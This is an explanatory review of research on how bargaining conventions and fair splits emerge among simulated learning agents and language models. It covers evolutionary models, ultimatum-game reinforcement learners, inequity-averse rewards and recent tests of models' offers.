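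Suppose the total is ten, claims are in whole units and each agent samples 30 past claims. Under an equal convention, some opponents mistakenly claim 6. An agent that claims 5 clashes with them, while one that gives way and claims 4 always gets 4. Giving way becomes as good as claiming 5 when six of the sampled claims are mistaken, because 5 × 24/30 = 4. Under a 6–4 convention, the better-off side gives way after five mistakes, because 6 × 25/30 = 5, and under an 8–2 convention it gives way after four. The side with the larger share has more to lose from each clash, so unequal conventions tend to end when that side gives way.

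If one claim in a hundred is a mistake, an event that needs six mistakes is roughly a hundred times rarer than one that needs five. As mistakes become rarer, this ratio grows without limit, so the population spends almost all its time at the convention that is hardest to leave, called the stochastically stable convention. When the parties are alike, this convention is the equal split.

An equal split depends on the parties being alike in how much they remember as well as in what they want. If sellers sample 40 past claims and buyers only 20, it takes proportionally more mistakes to make sellers give way. The convention that is hardest to leave then gives sellers two-thirds, provided the shares can be divided into small enough units. An AI agent with a long log of past deals could have this advantage over one that keeps no record between sessions.

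The result also depends on what kind of mistakes agents make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* models agents that deviate only in directions that would benefit them, and less often when they stand to lose more by deviating. In the long run, such agents equalise payoffs. If all self-serving deviations are equally likely, agents instead maximise the product of the two payoffs, which is the Nash bargaining solution. Both rules give the same division when the agents are alike. But if one agent earns 2 from every machine-hour and another earns 1, and they share ten hours, the first rule gives the more productive agent 3⅓ hours and the second gives it 5.

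An even more serious problem is that the long run can take a very long time to arrive. In the mixture of claims of 4 and 6, a third of agents claim 6, and claiming 5 doesn't earn more than claiming 4 until that share falls below a fifth. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000, 1,334 of the agents claiming 6 would have to try claiming 5 at the same time. If each had a 1% chance of trying it, only about 33 would do so at once.

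### How long agents stay stuck

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) measured such waiting times by simulation. Their agents claim 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each agent remembers the claims of its last m opponents and makes the claim that would do best against them, but with probability ε it chooses at random instead.

When no labels tell agents apart, the population ends up in one of two conditions. Under the equity norm, nearly everyone claims 50. In what Axtell and colleagues call the fractious state, agents claim 30 or 70 and almost never 50. An agent that has met only claims of 30 and 70 has no reason to try 50, because 70 succeeds against the same opponents and brings more. In one run with 100 agents, agents in the fractious state received on average about a quarter of the total, half of what they would get under the equity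 norm.

The time to escape the fractious state grew exponentially with both memory length and population size. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, escape took over 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 opponents, and on the order of a million when they remembered 18. With 100 agents who each remembered ten opponents, the fractious state lasted more than a billion periods.

People don't bargain with one another a million times each, as Axtell and colleagues note, but software agents might. At 1,000 rounds a second, a million rounds would take 17 minutes and a billion would take less than 12 days. If language-model agents spent a minute on each negotiation, a million rounds would take almost two years. Agents would also take longer to leave a bad convention if they kept a fuller record of past dealings, a feature developers might add to make them more competent.

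### Meaningless labels, unequal shares

Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent one of two labels, dark or light. The labels did not affect payoffs or abilities, but agents remembered dark and light opponents separately and could treat them differently. Runs with 50 agents of each label, memories of 20 and ε = 0.2 ended in several ways. In one, all agents split equally with everyone, regardless of label. In another, after 225 periods, agents split equally with their own kind, but when the groups met, dark agents claimed 70 and light agents claimed 30. In a third, the dark agents again split equally among themselves, but the light agents did not settle on a split with one another.

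A norm can therefore be fair within each group and unfair between them. The unfairness persists because each side makes the best reply to what it has seen the other side do, which confirms the other side's expectations. This can happen even if no agent is prejudiced or prefers its own group.

Dark agents abandon the unequal norm more readily than light agents do. A dark agent with 20 memories of light opponents switches from 70 to 50 once six of those opponents have claimed 50, because claiming 70 would then earn an average of only 70 × 14/20 = 49. A light agent stops claiming 30 only when fewer than eight of its 20 dark opponents claimed 70. Under the equity norm, an agent retreats to 30 once nine of its 20 opponents have claimed 70. These thresholds are consistent with the mathematical result that equality, both within and between groups, is the only stochastically stable state when memory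 is long and the population is much larger than the memory length. Yet even with ten agents of each label and memories of ten, escapes from the unequal state were so rare that Axtell and colleagues didn't measure how long they took.

How often such conventions arise is less certain. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the simulation and confirmed the decision rule with Axtell. With 100 agents that each remembered 20 opponents, unequal conventions never emerged. They appeared only in smaller populations with shorter memories, such as 20 agents that each remembered five opponents.

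Unequal conventions became much more common when Poza and colleagues had agents reply only to the most frequent claim in memory. For example, an agent might remember four claims of 30, three of 50 and three of 70. Under the original rule, the agent compares average earnings and claims 50, which earns 35 on average, while 70 earns 28. Under the new rule, it assumes every opponent will claim 30, so it claims 70. A language-model agent that sums up its history as "they usually back down" would reason in much the same way.

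Weisbuch (2017) reworked the model in *Persistence of discrimination*, changing how its agents learn. The revised model predicts that existing biases strengthen and last, rather than that classes emerge from nothing. The three studies give stronger support to the claim that an arbitrary label can keep an unequal convention in place than to the claim that chance alone will often create one. For AI agents, the initial bias could come from just a few early deals or one developer's more aggressive default settings.

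### When one group is much smaller

The labelled groups in these runs were equal in size. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 agents are light, the rest are dark, and agents meet at random. A light agent meets a dark opponent 91% of the time, while a dark agent meets a light one only 10% of the time. A light agent therefore needs about 22 rounds to collect 20 memories of the other group, and a dark agent needs about 198. As a result, the minority learns how to deal with the majority much sooner than the reverse.

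Whether this hurts the minority depends on what it learns first. If 45% of dark agents initially claim 70 from light ones, 20% claim 50 and 35% claim 30, a light agent does best by claiming 30. By the time dark agents have enough experience to respond, most light agents claim 30, so dark agents do best by claiming 70. O'Connor calls this disadvantage the cultural Red King effect, after a biological model in which the slower-evolving of two cooperating species gets the better deal. In O'Connor's simulations, minorities tended to get less simply because they met the majority often and the majority met them rarely. Risk aversion and existing discriminatory conventions made the effect stronger.

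Learning fast can also help a group. If 60% of dark agents start by claiming 30 and the rest divide evenly between 50 and 70, light agents do best by claiming 70, and because they learn faster, they reach that claim before dark agents do. Researchers who study a minority of AI agents should therefore vary the opening claims before concluding that small groups do worse. They should also vary group size separately from memory, since both affect how fast a group adapts.

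### Measuring arrival, escape and inequality

Researchers measuring time to convention need a definition that allows for error. Axtell and colleagues count the equity norm as reached when claims of 50 make up at least 1 − ε of every agent's memories. If researchers can't inspect memories, they can use the share of recent meetings in which both agents made the conventional claims. With ε = 0.2, an agent chooses at random 20% of the time, but a third of those choices match its best reply, so it departs from that reply only 13% of the time. Both agents therefore follow even a settled convention in only 75% of meetings, and a researcher using a 95% threshold would wrongly conclude that none had formed.

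Starting conditions strongly affect this measure. Poza and colleagues found that agents whose memories started almost empty and filled up as they played took longer to reach the equity norm than agents that began with memories full of random claims. An agent that remembers only one opponent's claim demands 70 if that claim was 30 and 30 if it was 70, so two-thirds of such agents begin at the extremes. Newly deployed AI agents with no history may behave the same way.

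To measure the time to escape from a convention, the researcher instead fills every agent's memory with that convention, lets the agents play and counts the periods until they reach another one. Some runs will end before the agents escape, and leaving those runs out would make the convention look less durable than it is. If the chance of escape stays constant, the average time to escape is roughly the total number of periods played in all runs divided by the number of escapes. If 50 runs of 100,000 periods produce no escapes, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the average is at least about 1.7 million periods.

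Axtell and colleagues multiply the escape rate by the lifetime of the society and treat the society as stuck if the result is below a small number such as 0.001. At one escape per million periods, a deployment that lasts 500 periods has a 0.05% chance of leaving its convention. The convention is effectively permanent for the deployment's users, even if the agents would eventually leave it in a much longer run.

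Averages over the whole population hide inequality between agents with different labels. If one group claims 70 from the other and the other claims 30, the average claim is 50, every deal succeeds and no surplus is lost. The researcher therefore has to record payoffs separately for meetings within each group and between groups. The overall gap also depends on group size. If agents split evenly within their own group and 70–30 across groups, two groups of 50 earn averages of about 60 and 40. If the disadvantaged group has only ten of the 100 agents, its members earn about 32 and the others about 52. The convention is the same in both cases, but members of the small group earn less because nearly all their meetings are with the other group.

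Repeated runs can show whether the label itself causes the advantage. If dark and light agents are otherwise identical, each should win about half of the unequal runs. If dark agents win 18 out of 20, the researcher should look for a difference in the starting memories, the prompts or the order of play. The researcher can also swap the labels in the middle of a run while leaving each agent's memories unchanged. If opponents respond to the label, the advantage should move with it.

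## Simulating agents that learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learners, such as Q-learners, need only the rewards from their own actions, whereas agents that imitate have to see who earns the most. When two learners rewarded only by their own payoffs play the ultimatum game together for long enough, they can settle on equal splits. This happens mainly because they keep meeting the same partner, so a responder can gain by refusing a low offer now to get a better one later.

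### Slow learning keeps offers high

*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) simulates learners that do not reason about the future. Two players divide ten units, and offers and thresholds run from 1 to 9. Each player keeps a score for every strategy and chooses a strategy with probability equal to its share of the total score. After each round, the player adds its payoff to the score of the strategy it used.

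Suppose a player's nine strategies start with equal scores that add up to 10. A proposer whose offer of 5 is accepted adds 5 to that strategy's score, which raises its chance of offering 5 again from 11% to 41%. A responder that accepts an offer of 1 raises its chance of using the same threshold again from 11% to only 19%. A refused offer adds nothing, so proposers turn to offers that succeed while responders are still learning to accept small ones. Small offers then become too rare for responders to learn much from them, as in Gale and colleagues' model. Learning also slows with experience, because once a player's scores total 1,000, a payoff of 5 changes any probability by at most half a percentage point.

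Roth and Erev ran several versions of this model, each with 100 pairs that started from random scores and played for 100,000 rounds. One version permanently drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. Another lets old experience fade by cutting every score by 0.1% a round, and credits 5% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies so that players keep trying them.

| Most common offer, out of 10 | Pairs without forgetting | Pairs with forgetting |
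|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 80 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 18 | 0 |

Without forgetting, about as many pairs settled on offers of 2 or of 3 as on 5. The generous offers were left over from early play, and the pairs shared no norm. With forgetting, offers kept falling, and all five pairs that Roth and Erev ran to a million rounds ended at the smallest offer. But results with and without forgetting looked much alike until about round 10,000, so no one could have told a lasting split from a slow decline in a shorter simulation.

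They also rotated partners among ten proposers and ten responders, and based the players' starting behavior on what people had done in the first two rounds of the four-country experiment. In the version with forgetting, the average offer fell from 4.5 at round 10 to about 4.1 at round 1,000 in the Israeli simulations, and from 5.0 to 4.7 in the Slovenian ones. So learners can preserve fairly generous offers among changing partners for a long time, but here the generosity came from the human starting data.

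### Two learners that meet every round

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, instead started their learners from random values and had them take future rewards into account. Two players take turns as proposer and responder and divide a total of 1. Offers and thresholds can each be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, which makes nine possible combinations. Each player uses the combination from the previous round as the state on which it bases its next action.

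Each player has one table for proposing and another for responding. A table holds a value, Q, for each of the three actions in each of the nine states. The player takes the action with the highest value in the current state, except that with probability 0.01 it picks an action at random. It then updates the value of the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [payoff + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

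Here s is the old state, a is the action and s′ is the new state. The final term is the value of the best action in the new state, which lets later rewards affect present choices. The formula has no term for the other player's payoff.

Zheng and colleagues let the pairs play 100 million rounds before measuring. Fair offers and thresholds dominated when the learning rate η was low and the discount factor γ was high. At η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, both players chose 0.5 about 85% of the time and 0.3 nearly all the rest of the time. The researchers also compared four kinds of learner in runs with more exploration.

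| η | γ | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | settles on 0.5 for both offer and threshold, or less often on 0.3 for both |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | settles on 0.3 for both |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | keeps changing, and proposers sometimes offer 0.5 to responders that would take 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | responders accept anything, and proposers choose almost at random |

The agents first learn to agree, which takes about 60,000 rounds. Against a partner that chooses at random, a responder earns 0.53 on average with a threshold of 0.3, 0.43 with 0.5 and 0.27 with 0.8, so responders soon stop using the 0.8 threshold. Proposers then stop offering 0.8 because they no longer need to. A proposer that offers 0.3 to a responder demanding 0.5 gets nothing, so that combination can't last either. The three remaining combinations are an offer and threshold of 0.5, an offer and threshold of 0.3, and an offer of 0.5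 with a threshold of 0.3.

The pairs then divide into fair and unfair ones. A proposer that is offering more than it needs to learns that the responder will accept 0.3. The responder, now receiving 0.3, sometimes tries a threshold of 0.5. If the proposer raises its offer, both players begin to earn a steady half and the fair split becomes entrenched. Otherwise, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3 and the pair settles into the unfair split. Values start between 0 and 1, but at γ = 0.9 a proposer that always keeps 0.7 builds up a value of 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 for its low offer. With η = 0.1, one refusal then lowers that value by at most a tenth. The 85% figure therefore mostly reflects how many pairs settled on half, rather than how often each pair split evenly.

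Strategies still shift somewhat late in the runs. In a fair pair, the responder may drift to a threshold of 0.3, as in the evolving populations. The proposer then lowers its offers, and the responder starts refusing low offers again. Unlike a strict responder in an evolving population, this responder can itself benefit later from refusing.

### When holding out pays

How long a responder should hold out is easiest to calculate if the roles are fixed. Accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). Refusing k offers and then receiving half in every round is worth γᵏ × 0.5/(1 − γ). Holding out is therefore worthwhile when

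γᵏ × 0.5 ≥ 0.3

At γ = 0.9, refusing four times is worthwhile because it leaves 0.656 × 0.5 = 0.33, but refusing five times leaves only 0.295, which is too little. At γ = 0.1, even one refusal loses more than it gains. The update rule gradually credits a refusal with the better offers that follow it, without the learners making this calculation.

The same formula helps explain why fairness declines as the low offer improves. Zheng and colleagues varied the low offer at η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

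| Low offer | Smallest γ at which one refusal can pay | Most refusals worth making at γ = 0.9 | Fair choices in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 15 | nearly all |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 4 | about 85% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | about half |

A responder that already gets 0.45 has little to gain from refusing. With a low offer of 0.3, fair and unfair outcomes were equally common at η = 0.12 and γ = 0.6, which is exactly where the approximation predicts that one refusal breaks even. The match should not be this close, because these players alternated roles. A player that responds only every second round waits twice as long for each better offer, so refusing once is worthwhile only if γ is at least 0.77, and at γ = 0.9 the player should refuse no more than twice. Still, Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern with fixed, random and alternating roles.

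The paper compares these results with human behaviour, noting that simulated responders would refuse offers below 0.2 about 80% of the time. The resemblance is loose, because people refuse low offers even from strangers they will never meet again, whereas the learners refuse in order to get better offers later.

### Is nothing else needed?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the players' drive to maximise long-run reward is enough to explain fairness, and that "exogenous factors are not needed". Their learners have no fairness term, no reputation system and nobody to imitate, but the result still depends on what the players can see, whom they meet and which offers they can make.

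The most direct evidence comes from a later study by the same group, *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. In one version of its model, the proposer's state contains only its own last offer. With no weight on fairness and the same η and γ, both players converged on 0.3. The change in information alone eliminated fairness, probably because the proposer can no longer tell whether the responder has just refused or accepted, and so cannot learn to raise its offer specifically after a refusal.

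The original set-up, by contrast, gives the proposer more information than the ordinary ultimatum game, where it learns only whether the responder accepted. If an offer of 0.5 is accepted in that game, the proposer cannot tell whether the responder's threshold was 0.5 or 0.3. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the state includes the responder's exact threshold, even after a successful deal. This resembles the reputations in Nowak and colleagues' model, except that only the partner sees the record.

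Repeated meetings matter at least as much. If the responder met a new, uninformed proposer every round, refusing would bring it no better offers, however patient it was. Researchers can test this by shuffling partners each round and keeping everything else the same, including γ. If offers stay near half after long training, something other than refusing low offers to get better ones later must be supporting them.

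Zheng and colleagues extended the model to 50 learners in a line, each with two neighbours, and more than 80% of choices were still fair. But each learner kept a separate table for each neighbour, so what it learned from one didn't affect how it treated the other. The simulation therefore shows fairness developing separately in many pairs, and cannot show whether learners would treat a newcomer fairly.

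*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes a two-dimensional version in which learners raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds. Two settings control how far these values move. Fairness increased when the two settings were unequal, and it was higher than in a comparable model of imitation. Low η and high γ again generally increased fairness. Because learners can reach values between the three original options, the result depends less on half being a preset option. However, neighbours on the grid still meet repeatedly.

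The three-option menu favors equal splits in two ways. First, an equal split starts out as the most profitable offer, because against a responder that chooses at random, offering 0.5 earns the proposer 0.33 on average, compared with 0.23 for offering 0.3 and 0.20 for offering 0.8. Second, when a responder refuses 0.3, the proposer can't try 0.35 or 0.4, so the smallest increase it can make is to 0.5.

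Patience alone doesn't single out an even split either. At γ = 0.9, a responder that gets 0.5 would still gain by refusing up to four times if it then received offers of 0.8. Such demands fail in the simulation because learners abandon the threshold of 0.8 before they can discover any long-run benefit. Zheng and colleagues also ran the game with options of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and fairness still emerged, though over a narrower range of η and γ. They acknowledge that real offers are continuous and suggest using neural networks to handle them. A useful intermediate test would allow every multiple of 0.05, since a finer grid could either raise or lower offers in Szolnoki and colleagues' spatial model.

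A partner that never learns is a further problem. If it always offers 0.3, a responder that values only its own payoff does best by accepting, and the partner keeps 0.7. Two learning agents can hold each other to an equal split only because each responds to the other's refusals. If a developer fixes one agent's offers before deployment, refusals can no longer change them.

Agents that learn only from their own payoffs can therefore arrive at fair splits if they are patient, meet repeatedly and can see enough of each other's behaviour. Fairness does emerge here, but under much narrower conditions than "no outside factor" implies. For strangers who never meet again, Roth and Erev's slow decline shows how existing generosity can persist, but not how patience could create it.

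### Paying agents to dislike inequality

Designers can avoid these restrictions by putting fairness into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with groups of five learners at DeepMind, using Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt penalties. In their games, agents move around a grid and collect apples at different times. Comparing rewards at each step would make an agent look rich merely because it had just eaten an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent j a running total that fades over time:

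eⱼ(now) = γλ · eⱼ(previous step) + rⱼ(now)

Here r is the reward from the game and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.95, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts as about 0.6 in an agent's running total. Each agent learns from its own r minus penalties for gaps between its total and the others' totals, so it has to observe how much they have earned.

In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Each agent would rather eat while the others clean, and agents that learned only from their own payoffs failed to cooperate. Guilt, a dislike of being ahead, helped considerably. Agents with this dislike learned that cleaning made more apples grow for the others, and groups of five found solutions in which two agents consistently cleaned. Envy didn't help in this way, because punishing an agent that doesn't clean does not directly make cleaning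 more attractive.

In Harvest, apples regrow only if enough are left nearby, so eating too many depletes the supply. An agent can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. In a group of five, an agent with an envy weight of 5 loses 12.5 units of reward when it trails one other agent by 10 apples, so it has a strong reason to fine those that eat too much. Even one envious agent out of five made harvesting more sustainable, although fines used up much of what the group produced. Guilt made only a small difference.

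Hughes and colleagues found that the penalties stopped helping when they arrived late. Without the delay, they had given agents an immediate signal of harm that the game's own rewards would reflect only much later. The results are therefore about learning to cooperate as well as sharing. Hughes and colleagues also found that guilty agents were easy to exploit, and that guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group was guilty.

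In a grid version of the dictator game, one agent could press a button to send its uneaten apples to another. Agents that learned only from their own payoffs kept their apples, as theory predicts, while guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often. This confirms that the agents learned to act on the preference they were given, but it doesn't show where such a preference could have come from.

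### Fairness without seeing others' rewards

Two companies' agents would seldom report their rewards to each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need for them to do so. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that prediction to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It still needs those observations and actions during training, and competing companies might also refuse to share them.

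Mohamed and colleagues compared different social preferences in a five-agent version of Cleanup. The most productive group consisted of benevolent agents, which gained when the others did well and could see their true rewards. It collected about 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents, which preferred smaller gaps in reward and relied on estimated rewards, collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and took roughly a fifth of the apples.

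Inequity-averse agents did worse when they saw the true rewards. An agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether. The successful agents corrected this mistake by also estimating how much others could expect to earn from their current positions. But when agents could see only part of the map, these estimates became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

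In a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's average return was −1,935. Depending on the weights and the game, an envy penalty that supported restraint in 2018 can evidently also lead agents to punish one another at a large loss to the group.

Equal treatment also depends on what the designer chooses to equalise. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1, none of the learners compensated for the difference. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the return.

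A learning procedure can promote fairness without including it in the reward. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, calculate two directions in which to change an agent's policy: one that raises its own return and one that raises the group's average. If the two conflict, they start with the direction for whichever return is lower and remove the part that would reduce the other return. For example, if an agent earns less than average, its own direction is (2, −1) and the group's is (0, 1), the corrected update is (2, 0), which raises the agent's return without initially reducing the group's.

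Kim and Sycara prove that if all agents use this rule and such conflicts keep recurring, their returns converge to the same value, given certain conditions on the size of the updates. The agents' rewards contain no fairness term, but equality is built into the update rule. Researchers who want to show that fairness emerges therefore have to inspect the update rule as well as the reward.

### Fair offers without strict responders

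The multi-objective study returns to the ultimatum game and shows why equal splits alone can hide a loss of resistance. Each player has one set of values for its payoff and another for fairness. It earns a fairness reward when both payoffs are equal, and chooses actions by combining the two:

combined value = (1 − ω) · payoff value + ω · fairness value

With a fairness reward of 0.2 and a weight ω of 0.2, players behaved much as they did without a fairness objective. At ω = 0.5, proposers always offered half, apart from random exploration, but most responders lowered their threshold to 0.3. The proposers' own fairness reward kept offers high, so responders no longer needed to threaten to refuse low ones. At ω = 0.8, most responders again demanded half.

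In the pair trained at ω = 0.5, the proposer routinely offers half, but the responder would often accept 0.3 from a payoff-only proposer. Offers alone would show fairness increasing steadily, even though the expectation of rejection that would uphold an even split as a norm has weakened.

The fairness reward also counts two payoffs of zero as equal. When players were rewarded only for fairness, they earned the same reward for refusing an offer of half as for accepting it, and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 became about equally common. Rewarding equality without also rewarding the size of the payoffs can therefore produce agents that reject even equal splits, leaving both players with nothing.

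In the version where the proposer saw only its own last offer, giving the responder alone a fairness objective was enough to restore equal splits. The proposer, still rewarded only for its own payoff, learned to offer half because the responder insisted on equality, a preference that was built into the responder's reward rather than learned through bargaining.

### Taking the fairness term away

To separate emergence from a rewarded trait, researchers can train the agents again without the fairness term and leave everything else unchanged.

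| Study | Where fairness enters | Behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | nowhere | mostly equal splits between repeated partners |
| Multi-objective study, both players see the last offer and threshold | an extra reward | still about 85% fair choices |
| Multi-objective study, proposer sees only its own last offer | an extra reward for the responder | low offers and low thresholds |
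| Hughes and colleagues | the reward | no apples given away, and poor group results |
| Mohamed and colleagues | the reward or the policy update | little cleaning in Cleanup |

Only the first two rows show fairness emerging among agents that learn from their own payoffs alone, and both describe the same basic simulation. In the other rows, the agents were rewarded for the trait they learned. Those results are useful for building fair agents, but they do not show that bargaining would produce fairness. Testing that would require retraining the agents without the added reward term, because switching it off in a trained agent would leave its learned habits in place.

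Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolving reinforcement learners could develop inequity aversion. A simulation could test this by letting each agent inherit its envy and guilt weights, use them in its reward while it learns, and reproduce according to how many apples it collects. If the weights started at zero and rose, selection on material payoff alone would have produced a preference for fairness. Guilt would probably have difficulty spreading at first, since guilty agents did well only in mostly guilty groups. A single envious agent could change how a group behaved in Harvest, but it would reduce its own payoff each time it fined another agent, while its neighbours shared the benefit.

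## Measuring one language model at a time

Unlike the learners in those simulations, language models have learned from text that describes the ultimatum game and its usual results. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, researchers gave the game to single models, one decision at a time. Mean offers ranged from 2% to 68% of the total, and changing a few words in the prompt shifted one model's mean offer across most of that range. Some models that offered large shares would accept almost any offer.

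### A procedure for one model

In a one-shot test, each decision takes place in a new conversation, so that nothing from an earlier game can influence it. For results that can be compared with human evidence, researchers should:

1. Record the exact model version, the date, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the output).
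2. Let the model propose any amount, in an ultimatum game and in a dictator game that differs only in whether the other player can refuse.
3. Show the model, as responder, every offer from zero to the whole total, many times each, instead of asking it for a threshold.
4. Vary the stakes, whether the opponent is a person or an AI, and whether the model acts for itself or for a client, in every combination.
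5. Repeat the test in several wordings, including some that disguise the game.

With 20 answers to the same offer, a measured rejection rate of 50% could be off by about 22 percentage points. With 50 answers, the margin is 14 points. But repeating a single prompt doesn't show how the model responds to other wordings. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Ten wordings with 20 answers each are therefore more informative than one wording with 200. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) bases its dictator-game tests on neutral rewordings for the same reason.

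### Six models in sixteen situations

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models with totals of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either an AI or a person. They collected 50 answers for each combination and gave the models no personality. The table shows their results from January 2026. The middle columns give changes in the offer in percentage points.

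| Model | Mean offer | Change when advising a person | Change when the responder is a person | Mean smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10 | +7 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1 | −24 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | −13 | +27 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −72 | −2 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +1 | +7 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5 | +13 | 36.3% |

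With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 70B offers about 92% when it plays for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advises a person. Its average resembles a university student's, but an average over both situations doesn't describe how the model behaves in either one.

The advising prompt also asks for help with "an economic problem", a phrase missing from the prompt in which the model plays for itself. The phrase may steer the model toward textbook game theory, with its minimal offers, so part of the 72-point drop could come from the wording rather than from having a client. Using the same opening in both prompts would show whether it does.

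Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the total grew. Llama 3.2 3B's offers fell the most, by about 16 points with each tenfold increase. Gemma's offers rose and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. Testing only $10 would therefore have made Llama 3.2 3B look far more generous than testing only $10,000.

The models also had to explain their offers, and many explanations for very generous offers mention the risk of rejection. In one, Mistral recommends keeping $1 and giving the other AI $9 to make sure of getting something. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) conclude that the apparently altruistic offers reflect this risk.

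However, the risk of rejection justifies offering 90% only if the proposer has very odd beliefs about responders. The proposer keeps 10% if the responder accepts, compared with 50% after an equal offer, so offering 90% earns more only if responders accept it over five times as often as they accept half. Llama 3.3 70B, which gives away nearly everything to another AI, would itself accept 10% on average. Either it greatly overestimates what others demand, or its explanation doesn't describe what produced the offer. Researchers can test this by telling the model how often responders accept each offer, or by removing the responder's right to refuse. If the risk of rejection explains the high offers, they should then fall sharply.

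### Why consumer products looked more alike

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated the experiment in June with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, with none of the extremes that Araujo and Uhlig had found. Gu's explanation is that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe, has drawn models towards human norms.

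GPT-5 mini doesn't fit that explanation well, because it also went through post-training but offered only 7.5%. The two studies also tested different kinds of systems. Araujo and Uhlig ran every model except GPT-5 mini on a consumer notebook, and four of their six models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Their system prompt required answers in a fixed format, whereas consumer products may have their own system prompts. Gu's abstract names the products but not their versions, and a name such as ChatGPT covers a series of changing models. Researchers could separate these effects by running one model version with and without the product's system prompt, then running several versions with the same prompt. If the offers vary with the prompt and not with the version, training doesn't explain the difference.

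Gu also found that offers rose by 4 to 25 points when the responder was a person. The smallest share the models would accept rose by 11 to 26 points when they acted for a person. He interprets this as "identity internalization", meaning that training on human feedback leads models to behave as if they were human.

Even a proposer that cared only about its payoff would offer people more if it expected them to refuse more often, which is a simpler explanation for the higher offers. Payoffs don't explain the higher thresholds as easily, since refusing a positive offer in a one-shot game only costs the client money. But the model may be predicting what a typical client would want, without treating itself as human. If so, its threshold should fall when the client says that only money matters.

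According to Gu, all five products also gave up 25% to 63% of the payoff they could have earned. Such figures should be read with care because offering too much and offering too little both raise them. Araujo and Uhlig's version of the measure assumes that people accept 25% or more, so a proposer can keep at most 75%. A proposer that offers half keeps 50%, giving up a third of what it could have earned. One that offers 20% gives up everything because the responder refuses.

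### When the other player cannot refuse

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared the two games in ten models, with 150 answers in each condition. They reused the instructions from the Indian village experiment, which point out that a proposer who wants the most money should make the smallest offer. People who read those instructions offered 19% on average.

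| Model | Mean ultimatum offer | Gives less as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

Half of the models gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal cannot explain their generosity. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish games with and without retaliation. The instructions may be partly responsible, since the ultimatum version contains a longer argument for the minimum offer and an explanation of why the responder should accept it. A model that follows advice in its prompt would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood both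 games.

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to an agent that maximizes only its own payoff. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. A model's developer is a poor guide to how it will bargain. GPT-5.1 offered 45% despite advice to offer as little as possible, while GPT-5 mini, from the same developer, offered 7.5% without that advice.

These are some of the newest models in the tests that name their model versions, and all date from 2025 or earlier. None of those tests covers GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so the bargaining behaviour of these three models needs new measurements.

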